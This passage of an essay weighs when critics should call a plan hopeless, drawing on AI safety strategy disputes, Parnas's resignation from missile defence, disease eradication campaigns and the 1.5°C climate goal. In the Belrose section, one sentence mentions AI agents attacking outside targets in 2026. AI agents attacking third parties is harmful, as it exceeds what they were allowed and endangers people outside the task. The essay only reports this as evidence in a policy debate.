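As for the fourth, the engineers who stay may lose heart and may stop sharing unfinished work with people who might criticise it. But silence can damage cooperation too. If the engineers later learn that she knew about the new models and said nothing, they will have good reason not to trust her.

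Some invented numbers show how the premises combine. Each engineer does 2 units of good a year on the monitor and would do 5 on the alternative. The critic persuades eight to leave. Five of them take up the alternative, three leave the field, and the 12 who stay become 30% less productive. The overall change is

(5 × 5) − (8 × 2) − (12 × 2 × 0.3) = 1.8 units

The criticism barely helps, even though the alternative is two and a half times as good. If only four people take up the alternative, the criticism causes a loss of 3.2 units. If five do, but each engineer was doing 3 units of good on the monitor, more than she estimated, the loss is 9.8 units. Finding places for all eight would raise the gain to 16.8 units.

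### Four things a critic can do

A critic can leave quietly, advise people in private, show publicly which step of the plan fails, or publicly call the whole effort hopeless. Each of these options requires more evidence than the one before it.

A critic who leaves quietly only needs to believe that she would do more good elsewhere, but her colleagues then learn nothing from her reasons. Some people leave so that they can speak out. The physicist Richard Ruquist explains in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars and a Good Job* that he resigned from a missile-defence contractor in 1987 to be free to criticise the programme.

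Private advice can work, but it may take a long time. In 1971 the US Navy asked the computer scientist David Parnas to review a new computer's design, which he found "incredibly inept". In the interview *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he recalls that he and scientists at the Naval Research Laboratory needed several years to persuade senior officers to stop the project. Contractors and civil servants had come to depend on it for their careers. Private advice is also a professional duty for software engineers under the code of ethics quoted in *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), which requires them to report promptly to their client or employer if they think a project is likely to fail.

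A critic who shows publicly that one necessary step of a plan will probably fail doesn't need to assess the rest. A plan can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely necessary step, so if that step has a 10% chance of working, the plan has at most a 10% chance. Supporters can check the critic's argument and perhaps find another way to do the step.

A critic who calls the effort hopeless is also ruling out the other ways to do the step. If there are five independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one works. A critic who has examined only one may badly underestimate the plan's chances, even if they are right about that one.

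### Candour and restraint

The main argument for candour is that few people can do AI safety work, and false hope wastes their time. If an experienced researcher knows that a method has already failed and doesn't say so, a newcomer may spend three years finding out.

When critics stay silent, other people also misjudge a plan's chances. Suppose 100 researchers know a plan well, and 60 of them expect it to fail. If all 40 optimists speak but only 10 of the pessimists do, an outsider will think that 80% of informed people expect success, when the true figure is 40%. Parnas encountered this kind of silence in missile defence. Scientists who knew that the system President Reagan had described was not real told Parnas that the project was still good for their laboratories.

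One reason for restraint is that critics often share blind spots. Most of the people who told Katja Grace in 2022 that slowing AI was hopeless belonged to the same small community and had read the same arguments, so their agreement was weaker evidence than the same number of independent judgments would have been. Confident pessimism also spreads because newcomers can't easily check it and so defer to it. Ladish's example of an alignment researcher who lost motivation after hearing Yudkowsky's forecasts suggests that it can affect experts too.

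A critic can address much of this worry by explaining how she reached her view. Her listeners can check a claim like "I tried this on three models and it failed", but they would have to defer to her if she said only that "nobody serious thinks this will work". If she took her opinion from someone else, she should say so, or her listeners will count the same judgement twice.

### What is true and what others will accept

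Rob Bensinger of MIRI thinks people talk too much about what others will accept. In *Politics is way too meta* (2021), he separates questions about whether a policy would work from questions about how voters and journalists will react to it. For example, commentators could discuss how much Hillary Clinton's private email server might harm national security, or they could spend all their time on how the story would affect her campaign. He thinks the second kind of question crowds out the first. A proposal can even become embarrassing because each person fears that someone else will find it embarrassing.

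Bensinger agrees that political feasibility matters. He recommends discussing it separately, especially when an idea is new, and suggests that an author can say it is outside the scope of an essay. One reader proposed that critics first ask whether the policy would achieve its goals, then whether the goals are good, then whether the policy is technically feasible, and only then whether it could pass.

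Bensinger claims that writers could get a policy adopted years sooner if they stopped remarking on its unpopularity, but he gives little evidence. Another reader pointed to cases where public opinion had moved against a government's policy, such as British support for immigration, which rose while the government was trying to reduce immigration. Bensinger's advice is still useful to critics. Someone who thinks inspectors could not verify a pause should say that first, because campaigners can test it, and only then add her guess that governments would refuse. But a campaigner deciding how to spend next year needs that guess too.

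On X in 2026, Bensinger made a similar complaint about AI safety itself. He accused many effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, of choosing their words for influence instead of saying what they believed. He singled out Dario Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy. He also said they applied the burden of proof unevenly, assuming that alignment was manageable until someone proved otherwise, but that governments could not coordinate until someone proved they could.

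Scott Alexander replied that these people had been open about the danger. Holden Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50%, and Amodei had said there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". They did not believe that every plan except a pause was hopeless, so they had not said so. Alexander supported working on several desperate plans at once, and complained that MIRI was trying to sabotage the other plans to force people into its own plan. He added that MIRI's early publicity had helped to interest the founders of AI companies in superintelligence.

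Someone who often talks to the former Open Philanthropy staff joined the discussion and said both Bensinger and Alexander were confused. In this person's view, Bensinger had described views that those staff did not hold, though some of the views fit Anthropic, and Alexander blamed MIRI too much.

Alexander's quotations are good evidence that these people did not hide their worries. They are not evidence against the complaint about the burden of proof, since someone can be frank about the danger and still judge two plans by different standards. Bensinger would have had a stronger case if he had quoted one named person on both alignment and treaties and compared the two. Because he criticised a loosely defined group, its members could easily reply that he did not know what they thought.

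### David Parnas and missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to destroy Soviet missiles in flight with weapons in space and on the ground, directed by computers. According to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), the SDI office asked Parnas and eight other scientists to advise on the computing, at $1,000 a day. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays explaining why. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, he was the first scientist known to have quit after being hired by the office. Others told the newspaper that he had acted too hastily, because the panel's job was to find problems and try to solve them.

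The main argument of Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Large programs always contain errors at first. They become reliable only after people have tested them in realistic conditions and repaired them in use.
2. Nobody could specify exactly what this software had to do, because the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys, even on the day of the attack.
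3. Nobody could test the software realistically without a nuclear war.
4. The war would be over before programmers could correct any errors.
5. So nobody could be confident that the system would work the first time, which would probably be the only time.

Parnas also considered whether advances such as better programming methods, artificial intelligence or mathematical proof might rescue the plan. A proof, for example, can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification describes the missiles that will arrive. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and that he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that.

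The rest of the panel, called the Eastport Study Group, answered that December in its *Summer Study 1985* (1985). The panel accepted that the reliability of complex software had fairly rigid limits and that a full-scale test was impossible. It also criticised the designs from SDI's contractors for treating the software as something to add at the end. But it concluded that engineers could develop the necessary software within several years if they changed the design of the whole system.

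The panel's solution was to let groups of satellites act largely on their own. It estimated that close coordination would improve performance by only about 20% in certain cases, so the system could do without most of it. Engineers could then test small parts and infer how the whole would perform, as they already did with nuclear missiles. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 out of 20 tests, about 80% of those missiles should hit theirs in a war, because one missile's failure doesn't usually cause another's.

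The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether the parts would fail independently. Suppose a defence has three layers, and each stops 80% of the warheads that reach it. Out of 10,000 warheads, an average of 80 get through. If there is also a 10% chance that a single software error disables all three layers, the average rises to about 1,070, because all 10,000 get through when the error occurs. Separate groups of satellites would make it harder for a fault to spread, but if they ran the same program, a decoy that fooled one group would probably fool them all.

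Parnas had the stronger argument in this debate. Bowyer, who has taught the debate to engineering students, simplifies it to Parnas saying "We can't test it" and the panel member Charles Seitz replying "We can build it". Bowyer thinks Seitz never refuted Parnas's technical argument.

However, the two sides were partly judging different goals. Parnas took Reagan at his word and asked whether the system could be trusted to make missiles obsolete. The Eastport group did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but thought they could make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed, which even an unreliable defence might do. Parnas also had to answer people who wanted to fund SDI for the sake of the research, even if the shield never worked. The shield's likely failure was not enough to show them that the programme had little value, so his last essay argues that military funding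 of computing research is inefficient and ineffective.

The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, published in 1987, covers lasers and particle beams and largely leaves software aside. It estimates that chemical lasers needed at least 100 times more power, and excimer lasers at least 10,000 times more energy per pulse. Even in the best circumstances, scientists would need a decade or more of intensive research before they could make an informed decision about whether such weapons could work.

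This claim was more cautious than Parnas's, because the physicists said only that nobody yet had enough information to tell whether the weapons were possible. They were also harder to dismiss as hostile outsiders, since a senior Pentagon official had endorsed an independent study by a body like theirs, according to Physics Today. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* still objects that the physicists had not justified their estimated timetable of a decade. The objection is reasonable, because measuring how far a laser falls short is much easier than predicting how long the improvement will take, but it does not change the measured shortfall.

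The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, examined the software again in 1988, with both Parnas and Seitz on its advisory panel. Its report *SDI* (1988) finds a "significant probability" of catastrophic failure in the system's first real battle, defined as losing at least 90% of its performance. SDI officials answered that the military had deployed other systems, such as Minuteman missiles, without testing them completely. The Eastport group had already explained that missiles are easier to trust because they do not depend on one another.

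Congress meanwhile cut the programme's budget, granting $3.5 billion of the $4.8 billion the administration requested for the 1987 fiscal year. The Scientist's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast* attributes the cuts partly to SDI's falling technical credibility and partly to anger over the administration's new reading of an arms treaty. The United States never built the space-based defence (Jacky, *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*), so nobody tested Parnas's prediction. It is hard to say how much his resignation contributed to the defence not being built, especially since the Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards.

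Missile defence continued. Later plans aimed to stop a handful of warheads from a small country or an accidental launch, which Bowyer thinks may be feasible because engineers could build in a large safety margin. Science Spot's *New Study* credits the physicists with shifting money from beam weapons to more realistic interceptors, though this appears to be the society's own account of its influence. If that account is right, the physicists' criticism of particular weapons redirected effort to another approach, while Parnas's broader verdict did not persuade the government to give up missile defence.

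Parnas also benefited from good timing. R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?* describes research by the historian Rebecca Slayton, who found that when computer experts criticised missile defence in the 1960s, opponents easily dismissed them as pessimists. By the 1980s their profession had more standing. A good warning may achieve little if the people who hear it don't yet respect the critic's expertise.

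### Holden Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute

In May 2012 Karnofsky, who then helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, which renamed itself MIRI the following year. The institute hoped to work out the theory of a "Friendly" AI, whose goals would be reliably good for humanity, and perhaps to build one. Karnofsky had three main objections to the plan:

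- A powerful AI that pursued a supposedly Friendly goal would still be extremely dangerous, because a mistake in the theory could be fatal.
- The institute had neglected "tool" AI, which would give people information and leave them to act on it, as a mapping program suggests a route.
- Its account of the future required many specific assumptions to be true.

He also thought the institute was poorly run and had achieved little to justify its confidence in its own reasoning. He did not recommend it to donors, but he wrote that he hoped to hear arguments that would change his mind, or to see the institute fix the problems. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, accepted much of the criticism of its past management, while Yudkowsky disputed the idea that tools would be easier to make safe.

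The two sides met again in 2013, and Open Philanthropy (2014) published a transcript. Karnofsky began by saying that he and two advisers, Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, often complained about MIRI's strategy, but he said he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why. He wanted to know whether MIRI should build a Friendly AI or publish research for others, whether its technical work would be useful in either case, and whether it was attracting the right people.

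Yudkowsky answered that he had never had much hope of giving safety results to a careless project about to finish a dangerous AI. He thought developers would have to design for safety from the beginning. Steinhardt thought this was a matter of degree, because the more technical work researchers did in advance, the later a developer could add safety. Amodei asked whether a larger AI would be unsafe if it included a vision system that was trained by statistical methods and that nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky was basically happy to include such a system for perception, but much more worried about parts that could change the AI's own code.

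These answers let Karnofsky narrow the disagreement from whether MIRI had a bad strategy to the stage at which a developer had to plan for safety and the parts of a system the plan had to cover.

Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell, later funded MIRI. It gave $500,000 in 2016, even though its advisers were mostly unimpressed by the research, and $3.75 million in 2017, after an outside machine learning expert reviewed some of the work very favourably. By 2020 it had recommended about $14 million in total.

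Karnofsky was by then willing to fund projects that would probably fail, so the grants do not show that his critique was wrong. He was right about the management, and MIRI's later move from research to campaigning suggests he was also right to doubt that a small institute would work out how to build a Friendly AI. But MIRI was right that advanced AI deserved serious attention long before most experts agreed. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had changed his mind about the importance of the risk, and he later made it his main work.

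The evidence on tool AI is mixed. Early language models mostly answered questions, much as Karnofsky had imagined. Companies then turned them into agents that act on their own, because agents are more useful.

If Karnofsky had persuaded every donor in 2012 that the institute was hopeless, it might have closed before he came to share its main concern. Because he had criticised particular claims and asked for answers, he could drop one criticism without withdrawing the others.

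### Nora Belrose's charge that a pause would do harm

In her 2023 essay "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that governments were very unlikely to agree to a global pause. But her main argument was that a pause would do harm even if campaigners won one. She expected this for three reasons:

- Researchers learn to make AI safe by testing ideas on real systems and correcting their mistakes. A pause would limit them to models like GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.
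- Chips would keep improving. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the same money buys 16 times as much computing after ten years. When the pause ended, AI could suddenly leap ahead, leaving little time to correct mistakes.
- Development would move to countries that had not joined, or to secret laboratories, where people would take less care.

She also feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce a global pause could become a permanent tyranny.

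To support the first reason, Belrose pointed to the years before 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and, in her view, produced little of value. She was optimistic about research on real systems because developers can read and change every number inside an AI model, while nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Critics replied that developers can read the numbers without understanding them.

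Critics who argue that a plan will merely fail must also show that its supporters, who would lose only their time, have something better to do with it. Critics don't need to show this if the plan would do harm, because doing nothing would then be better, and a more effective campaign for the plan would only make things worse.

But the critic then has to say which version of the plan is harmful, and how harmful. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a well-enforced international pause by one percentage point and the chance of a badly enforced national pause by two. On Greenblatt's 2025 figures, the first effect lowers total takeover risk by 0.38 percentage points. The campaign then does net harm only if a badly enforced pause would raise takeover risk by more than 19 points. Belrose gave reasons to expect harm but did not estimate its size.

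Belrose's second and third reasons apply mainly to the proposals of that time, which she thought would in practice stop training only in a few Western countries and would not restrict chips. MIRI's draft treaty and the AI Futures Project's Plan A both try to fix these weaknesses, whether or not she influenced them. Unlike MIRI's halt, Plan A would also give researchers new models to test. Neither plan fully addresses her worry about tyranny.

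Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little supports her first reason, but his view that extra time had become valuable by 2026 weakens it. The attacks by OpenAI agents on outside targets in 2026 also make it harder to argue that developers already have alignment under control.

### When each act is justified

The conditions below are an inference from these three cases, and other cases might suggest different ones.

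- **Leaving quietly** is justified when the critic would do more good elsewhere and her colleagues would gain little from hearing why. If she knows that the plan endangers other people, she should at least tell someone who can act on it.
- **Advising in private** is justified whenever she may know something that the people in charge do not. She should start by asking what they are doing and why, as Karnofsky did in 2013. If they depend on the project for their careers, like the Navy's contractors, she may have to go to the people above them.
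- **Showing publicly which step fails** is justified when outsiders are paying for the plan or relying on it, and when they can check her evidence. She doesn't need to prove that the whole plan will fail. If she thinks it would do harm, she should specify which version, as Belrose partly did.
- **Calling the whole effort hopeless** is justified only if the failing step is necessary, she has examined the likely repairs, and people have something better to do. She must also be clear about which goal is out of reach. Parnas came close to meeting these conditions for the perfect shield that Reagan had promised, but not for a partial defence meant to make an attacker hesitate.

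## Disease eradication and climate targets: efforts judged impossible

Pessimistic forecasts have been tested more clearly in public health than in missile defence, because governments have gone ahead with campaigns that experts thought hopeless. They have launched seven campaigns to eradicate a human disease, which means permanently reducing new infections to zero worldwide. Only the smallpox campaign has succeeded so far. People have also long doubted that governments could limit global warming to 1.5°C, the goal adopted in Paris in 2015. In 2026 the United Nations concluded that the world would exceed that limit.

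### Smallpox and the vote of 1966

In 1953, the first head of the World Health Organization (WHO) suggested eradicating smallpox, and the Soviet Union proposed it again in 1958, according to *The World Health Organization and global smallpox eradication*. The World Health Assembly, WHO's decision-making body, agreed in 1959. But governments contributed little money, and by 1966 the campaign had made little progress.

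By then eradication had a poor reputation. Campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and a campaign against malaria was using at least 20% of WHO's funds and falling behind. Henderson and Klepac (2013), in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, recount that WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, shared the growing view that eradicating a disease was impossible. At the Assembly's request, he still presented a ten-year plan to eradicate smallpox, which would cost WHO $2.4 million a year. Delegates usually settled such matters quickly and without a vote, but they debated this plan for three days and approved it with 60 votes, two more than it needed.

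Candau's doubts were reasonable, but the evidence for them was weaker than it looked. The other failures involved different diseases, and the smallpox campaign's progress had been slow since 1959 mostly because it lacked money.

The first part of the plan was mass vaccination. Suppose each smallpox patient infects five other people when nobody is immune. If 80% of people are immune, each patient infects only one other on average, and if more than 80% are immune, the disease dies out. The programme aimed to vaccinate 80% of each country's population, according to *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs*. But India had at least 550 million people, so reaching 80% would have left at least 110 million unprotected. Smallpox could keep spreading wherever enough of them lived close together.

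The second part, surveillance and containment, dealt with this problem. Every health centre was to report its number of smallpox cases each week, even if that number was zero. A team of two or three then went to each outbreak, vaccinated everyone nearby and looked for more cases. The teams could stop an outbreak without vaccinating the whole country, because almost every patient had an obvious rash and people without symptoms didn't spread the disease.

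In India, reports of smallpox cases passed through so many offices that they usually arrived too late. The programme therefore sent 130,000 health workers to search every village, and later every house, in ten-day sweeps. The first searches found tens or hundreds of cases in places that had reported none. A little more than 18 months later, the searchers found India's last case. In Indonesia, a single worker could cover a wide area by showing schoolchildren a picture of the rash and asking who had it.

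D. A. Henderson, who led the smallpox programme, thought good vaccine had mattered even more than surveillance. In 1967 perhaps 80% of the vaccine was seriously substandard. If a country vaccinates 80% of its people with a vaccine that works half the time, it protects only 40% of its population. WHO recruited experts to write a production manual and help laboratories improve, and by 1973 all the vaccine met its standards. The vaccine could also survive tropical heat for a month. A new two-pronged needle used a quarter of the usual dose, and workers could learn to use it in 15 minutes. With good vaccine, Kenya, Uganda, Tanzania and Malawi eliminated smallpox before they had set up surveillance and containment.

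An early success also made the global goal more believable. The United States paid for a campaign in 18 countries of West and Central Africa, some of which had the world's highest smallpox rates and weakest health services. It went better than its planners expected. Between 1967 and 1973, the number of countries worldwide where smallpox was endemic fell from 31 to five.

Even so, Henderson was not confident of success until 1975. The last natural case occurred in Somalia on 26 October 1977. He later said that success "hung in the balance on many occasions", and that any of several obstacles, including wars and floods, could have stopped the programme without help from unexpected events or special measures. His account is relevant to Southwood and Wiens's question of whether an achievement was a fluke. Candau's forecast was wrong, but if Henderson is right, it may not have been a mistake to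 give the campaign a low chance in 1966.

### Malaria and the return to control

The malaria campaign began in 1955 with much more support. It relied on workers spraying the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT once or twice a year, which killed mosquitoes that rested there. If spraying stopped transmission for long enough, the parasites would die out in people, and spraying could end.

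*Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)* (Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso, 2011) describes the debate at the start of the programme. Supporters wanted to act quickly because mosquitoes in Greece had become resistant to DDT in 1951. They also thought that eradicating malaria would be cheaper in the long run than controlling it forever. Critics doubted that eradication could work where roads were poor and health services barely existed. They worried that people would lose their natural immunity while spraying protected them, and be in greater danger if it stopped. Above all, nobody knew how to eradicate malaria in tropical Africa.

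The programme's planners assumed they already knew enough. They saw little need for research, discouraged countries from adapting the method, and abandoned older measures such as draining marshes. One UNICEF official expected four or five years of spraying and three years of follow-up.

The programme then ran into several kinds of trouble:

- **Resistance.** More mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides, and some in southern Mexico avoided sprayed walls. By 1960 researchers had confirmed that some malaria parasites could survive chloroquine, the main drug. *A Research Agenda to Underpin Malaria Eradication* adds that some mosquitoes bit people outdoors, where indoor spraying could not reach them.
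- **Weak health services.** After spraying ended, someone had to find and treat the remaining cases. Sri Lanka had been a model for training malaria specialists, but its surveillance system failed to respond to four years of deterioration before an epidemic in 1968–69.
- **Funding.** The United States had provided more than 85% of WHO's special malaria fund, and stopped contributing in 1963.

In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that some countries could not eradicate malaria soon. It recommended control in those places, calling it "a necessary and valid step towards the ultimate goal of eradication". This was a sensible judgement about method and timetable, and the Assembly kept eradication as its goal.

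Funders responded as though the Assembly had given up. UNICEF and other agencies moved their support from malaria to general health programmes. *The Global Health System* puts aid for malaria control from 1975 to 1994 at less than $20 million a year. The eradication campaign had spent more than $2.5 billion between 1957 and 1975, or about $130 million a year. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, but the fall was clearly large. Severe epidemics followed in the Indian subcontinent and Turkey, though expensive insecticide and unusual weather also contributed.

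The redirection had benefits too. It ended an attempt to use one method everywhere, and some of the money went to basic health services that many countries badly needed. The failure also helped revive research, including a WHO programme on tropical diseases in the 1970s. Countries that had already eliminated malaria mostly kept it out, a result that *A sticky situation* calls unexpected. But malaria control needed steady funding, which the funders who gave up on eradication did not provide.

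### Two views of malaria in 2019

Half a century later, two expert groups again considered whether to aim for malaria eradication. WHO's advisory group, which presented its conclusions in August 2019, projected that even on its most optimistic assumptions, Africa would still have 11 million cases a year in 2050 with only the existing tools. *Some lessons for malaria from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative* (González-Silva and Rabinovich, 2021) explains that the group considered eradication far out of reach while the world had more than 200 million cases a year. The group wanted countries to concentrate on getting back on track with their existing goals.

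A few weeks later, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* concluded that the world could eradicate malaria by 2050. It asked for about $2 billion more a year, along with better management and new tools.

The two groups disagreed less about the science than their conclusions suggest. Both expected malaria to survive in parts of Africa if efforts continued much as before. The commission thought a deadline would help attract the money and research needed to change this. The advisory group feared that a deadline without a known cost or method would lead to another failure like the one in 1969. They disagreed partly about whether setting a target makes success more likely, and the history of malaria supports both sides. The 1955 target raised a lot of money and eliminated malaria from many countries, but support collapsed when the campaign missed it.

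### Polio after the missed deadline

In 1988 the World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate polio by 2000. Henderson called this "an emotional rather than a rational decision", because the campaign had no plan or budget. But a similar campaign was already succeeding in the Americas.

The campaign missed its deadline, but came close. In 2001 the world recorded only 483 cases, according to *The Tortoise and the Hare*. Within two years the total had passed 1,900, with most cases in India. Nigeria had 28 cases in 2000 and 1,122 in 2006.

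That year Isao Arita, Miyuki Nakane and Frank Fenner argued in the journal *Science* that the campaign should give up eradication and aim for effective control. It was hard to accuse them of lacking ambition, because Arita had succeeded Henderson as head of the smallpox programme and Fenner had chaired the commission that certified its success.

The best-known reply came from Kimberly Thompson and Radboud Duintjer Tebbens in *The Lancet* in 2007. They modelled two ways of controlling polio in low-income countries for 20 years:

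| Policy | Cost over 20 years | Paralysed patients per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on routine vaccination | $3.5 billion | About 200,000 |
| Vaccinate enough to keep cases low | $10 billion | About 1,500 |

They concluded that eradication would be cheaper than control and prevent more cases, even if achieving it cost several billion dollars more. They also found that a wavering commitment was the worst choice, since it led to high costs, many cases and no eradication.

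This was a good reply to anyone who thought control would be cheap, but the conclusion held only if eradication was technically achievable, which Arita and his colleagues doubted. Suppose control costs $10 billion and another eradication attempt costs $6 billion. If the attempt fails, control is still needed at the same cost, so the attempt saves money on average only if its chance of success is above 60%. Counting the children it would save from paralysis lowers that threshold, but someone still has to estimate the chance of success.

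Later events partly supported both sides. *Global Polio Eradication* (Bahl, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2018) reports that India, which had looked like one of the hardest places, had its last case in 2011. Polio has three types, and *Addressing the Challenges and Opportunities of the Polio Endgame* (Patel and Cochi, 2017) notes that an international commission certified the eradication of type 2 in 2015. A commission later certified the eradication of type 3. But type 1 was still spreading in Afghanistan and Pakistan, where recorded cases rose from 12 in 2023 to 99 in 2024 before falling in 2025. The campaign then planned to cut its 2026 budget by 40% because donors were giving less. Eradication is still incomplete 20 years after Arita and his colleagues proposed control and 26 years after the original deadline.

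The campaign also had drawbacks beyond its expense. Polio was not among the 20 most serious health problems in most developing countries. According to *From legacy to integration in the Global Polio Eradication Initiative*, campaign leaders often worked around weak government health services to move faster and keep control of the work. Some people interviewed for that research defended this as necessary for eradication, but it meant that a country could run excellent polio campaigns while its routine vaccination remained poor.

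### Why smallpox was easier

The biggest difference between the three diseases is how easily health workers could find the people who were spreading them.

| | Smallpox | Malaria | Polio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of infection | An obvious rash | Often none, and some parasites hide in the liver for months or years | Usually none |
| Main tool | One dose of a vaccine that tolerates heat | Repeated spraying of houses | Several doses of a vaccine that needs refrigeration |
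| How the tool could fail | Laboratories made weak vaccine | Mosquitoes became resistant or bit outdoors | The weakened virus in the vaccine could regain strength and spread |

Smallpox teams could see nearly every infection, but only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis. A chain of 200 polio infections therefore has a 37% chance of paralysing nobody, and health workers may not notice it. A team that responds only to paralysed patients will always arrive late. In Sudan, polio once spread undetected for about five years.

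The oral polio vaccine also causes some outbreaks, because it contains live, weakened virus that occasionally mutates. One such outbreak in Nigeria paralysed 278 people between 2005 and 2009. Health authorities removed type 2 virus from the oral vaccine worldwide in April 2016, but outbreaks of vaccine-derived virus continued in several countries, as *The Fight against Poliovirus Is Not Over* describes.

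Some of these differences were visible in advance. Smallpox also had no animal host, and a blister at the vaccination site showed whether the vaccine had worked. When experts met in 1980 to choose the next disease to eradicate, Henderson and Fenner told them that no other disease was suitable. Henderson recalled that organisers invited neither of them to later meetings on the subject. He eventually made an exception for guinea worm, a parasite people catch from drinking water. By 2013 the campaign against it had made good progress but was 13 years past its deadline.

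### Scoring the feasibility of 1.5°C

Keeping global warming below 1.5°C was physically possible when governments adopted the goal, but it was harder to judge whether they could cut emissions quickly enough. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp divided this problem into three questions based on Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's work: which actions the goal requires, when and where people would have to take them, and who could do so. For each action, they compared the economic and political burden on the people responsible, including lost votes, with their capacity to bear it.

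Phasing out coal is harder in some countries than in others. By 2019 more than 50 countries, cities and states had promised to phase out ordinary coal power, but their promises covered less than 1% of the emissions expected from the world's existing coal power stations. Most of the coal power stations in these places were over 35 years old, and they usually produced less than 20% of the electricity. In China, the average coal power station was 12 years old, and coal supplied about 70% of the country's electricity. Closing China's coal power stations would therefore waste much more investment and require far more new supply.

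Jewell and Cherp thought too few governments and companies could bear the costs of acting, so they rejected the common view that governments lacked only the will. They acknowledged rare exceptions, such as Pakistan, which built a nuclear power station with an economy about a quarter of the size that countries usually needed, because it wanted to keep up with India. They correctly forecast that costs would fall and capacities would grow, but not in time to stay below 1.5°C.

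Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021), in *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, turned this approach into a scoring system. They assessed computer-modelled scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C on 24 indicators in five groups: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. For each decade, they rated each indicator as a low, medium or high concern. For example, a rise in wind power's share of electricity of more than 10 percentage points in a decade was a medium concern, and a rise of more than 20 points was a high one. IIASA, the research institute where several of the team worked, describes a high concern as a change that would be unprecedented and speculative.

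The institutional indicator compares how fast a region would have to cut emissions with how well its governments are likely to function. Concern is rated high if emissions per person must fall by more than 20% in a decade and the quality of government is below a set level. Rich countries had fairly few problems, while Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and a group that includes Russia had serious ones. Institutional concerns were larger than any other kind, and very few scenarios came near physical limits on wind, sunlight or biomass.

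The researchers also found that immediate action caused more disruption at first, but delay made the task harder later and raised greater feasibility concerns overall. Someone who rejects early cuts as unrealistic may therefore be choosing a plan that is less realistic over the whole century.

Combining the scores is harder to justify. The researchers used a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so that a good result in one group could not easily make up for a bad one in another. This works only when high scores are good. If low, medium and high concern count as 1, 2 and 3, a low concern makes up for a high one too easily. A scenario with one of each gets √(1 × 3) = 1.7, which looks better than a scenario with two medium concerns, at √(2 × 2) = 2, even though the first may still fail because of its one serious problem. The institutional finding is more reliable because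 the researchers also looked at each group separately.

Scores based on past experience can also be too pessimistic. According to the UN Environment Programme, solar and wind power have grown faster since 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. The researchers expected that such limits could shift quickly and presented their scores as a guide to possible problems, not a final verdict.

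*Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (2024) estimated that the most ambitious scenarios had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C if limits on what governments could manage were ignored. With those limits included, the best chance fell to between 5% and 45%. The range is wide because researchers know much less about how quickly governments can improve than about how much power a wind turbine produces.

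### Exceeding the limit and coming back

In September 2026 UNEP called staying below 1.5°C impossible for the first time, having previously called it unlikely. Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon* quotes UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, who wrote that the goal "must now be approached from above", meaning that temperatures would exceed 1.5°C for several decades before people tried to bring them back down, partly by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Irish Times' *Battle to halt global heating at 1.5 degrees is lost* (2026) adds that warming exceeded 2°C in most scenarios and that a return to 1.5°C was uncertain.

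UNEP's annual report on emissions followed in October. Its best scenario has a 66% chance of limiting peak warming to 1.7–1.8°C and about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the cuts this would require with what countries have promised:

| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Best scenario | −18% | −45% |
| Countries keep all their current promises | −5% to −8% | −11% to −15% |

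The new scenario keeps 1.5°C as a long-term goal but makes the remaining task look smaller. UNEP's summary, which appears in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the gap between promised and required emissions in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes. Under the previous year's scenario, which assumed that cuts had begun in 2020, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. The 9-billion-tonne difference comes from the change of scenario, not from emissions cuts. UNEP had good reason to stop measuring progress against a path that was no longer available, and its summary gives both figures. But if it lowered the standard every few years, governments could keep failing to make the required cuts without the reported gap growing.

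Governments have still made progress since they adopted the goal. At the time of the Paris agreement, researchers projected warming of about 3–3.5°C this century. By 2025, the projection was 2.3–2.5°C if countries kept their promises and about 2.8°C under their existing policies, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Not all of this progress is due to the goal, because cheap solar power would probably have spread without it. Still, UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions.

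### Whether to declare the target lost

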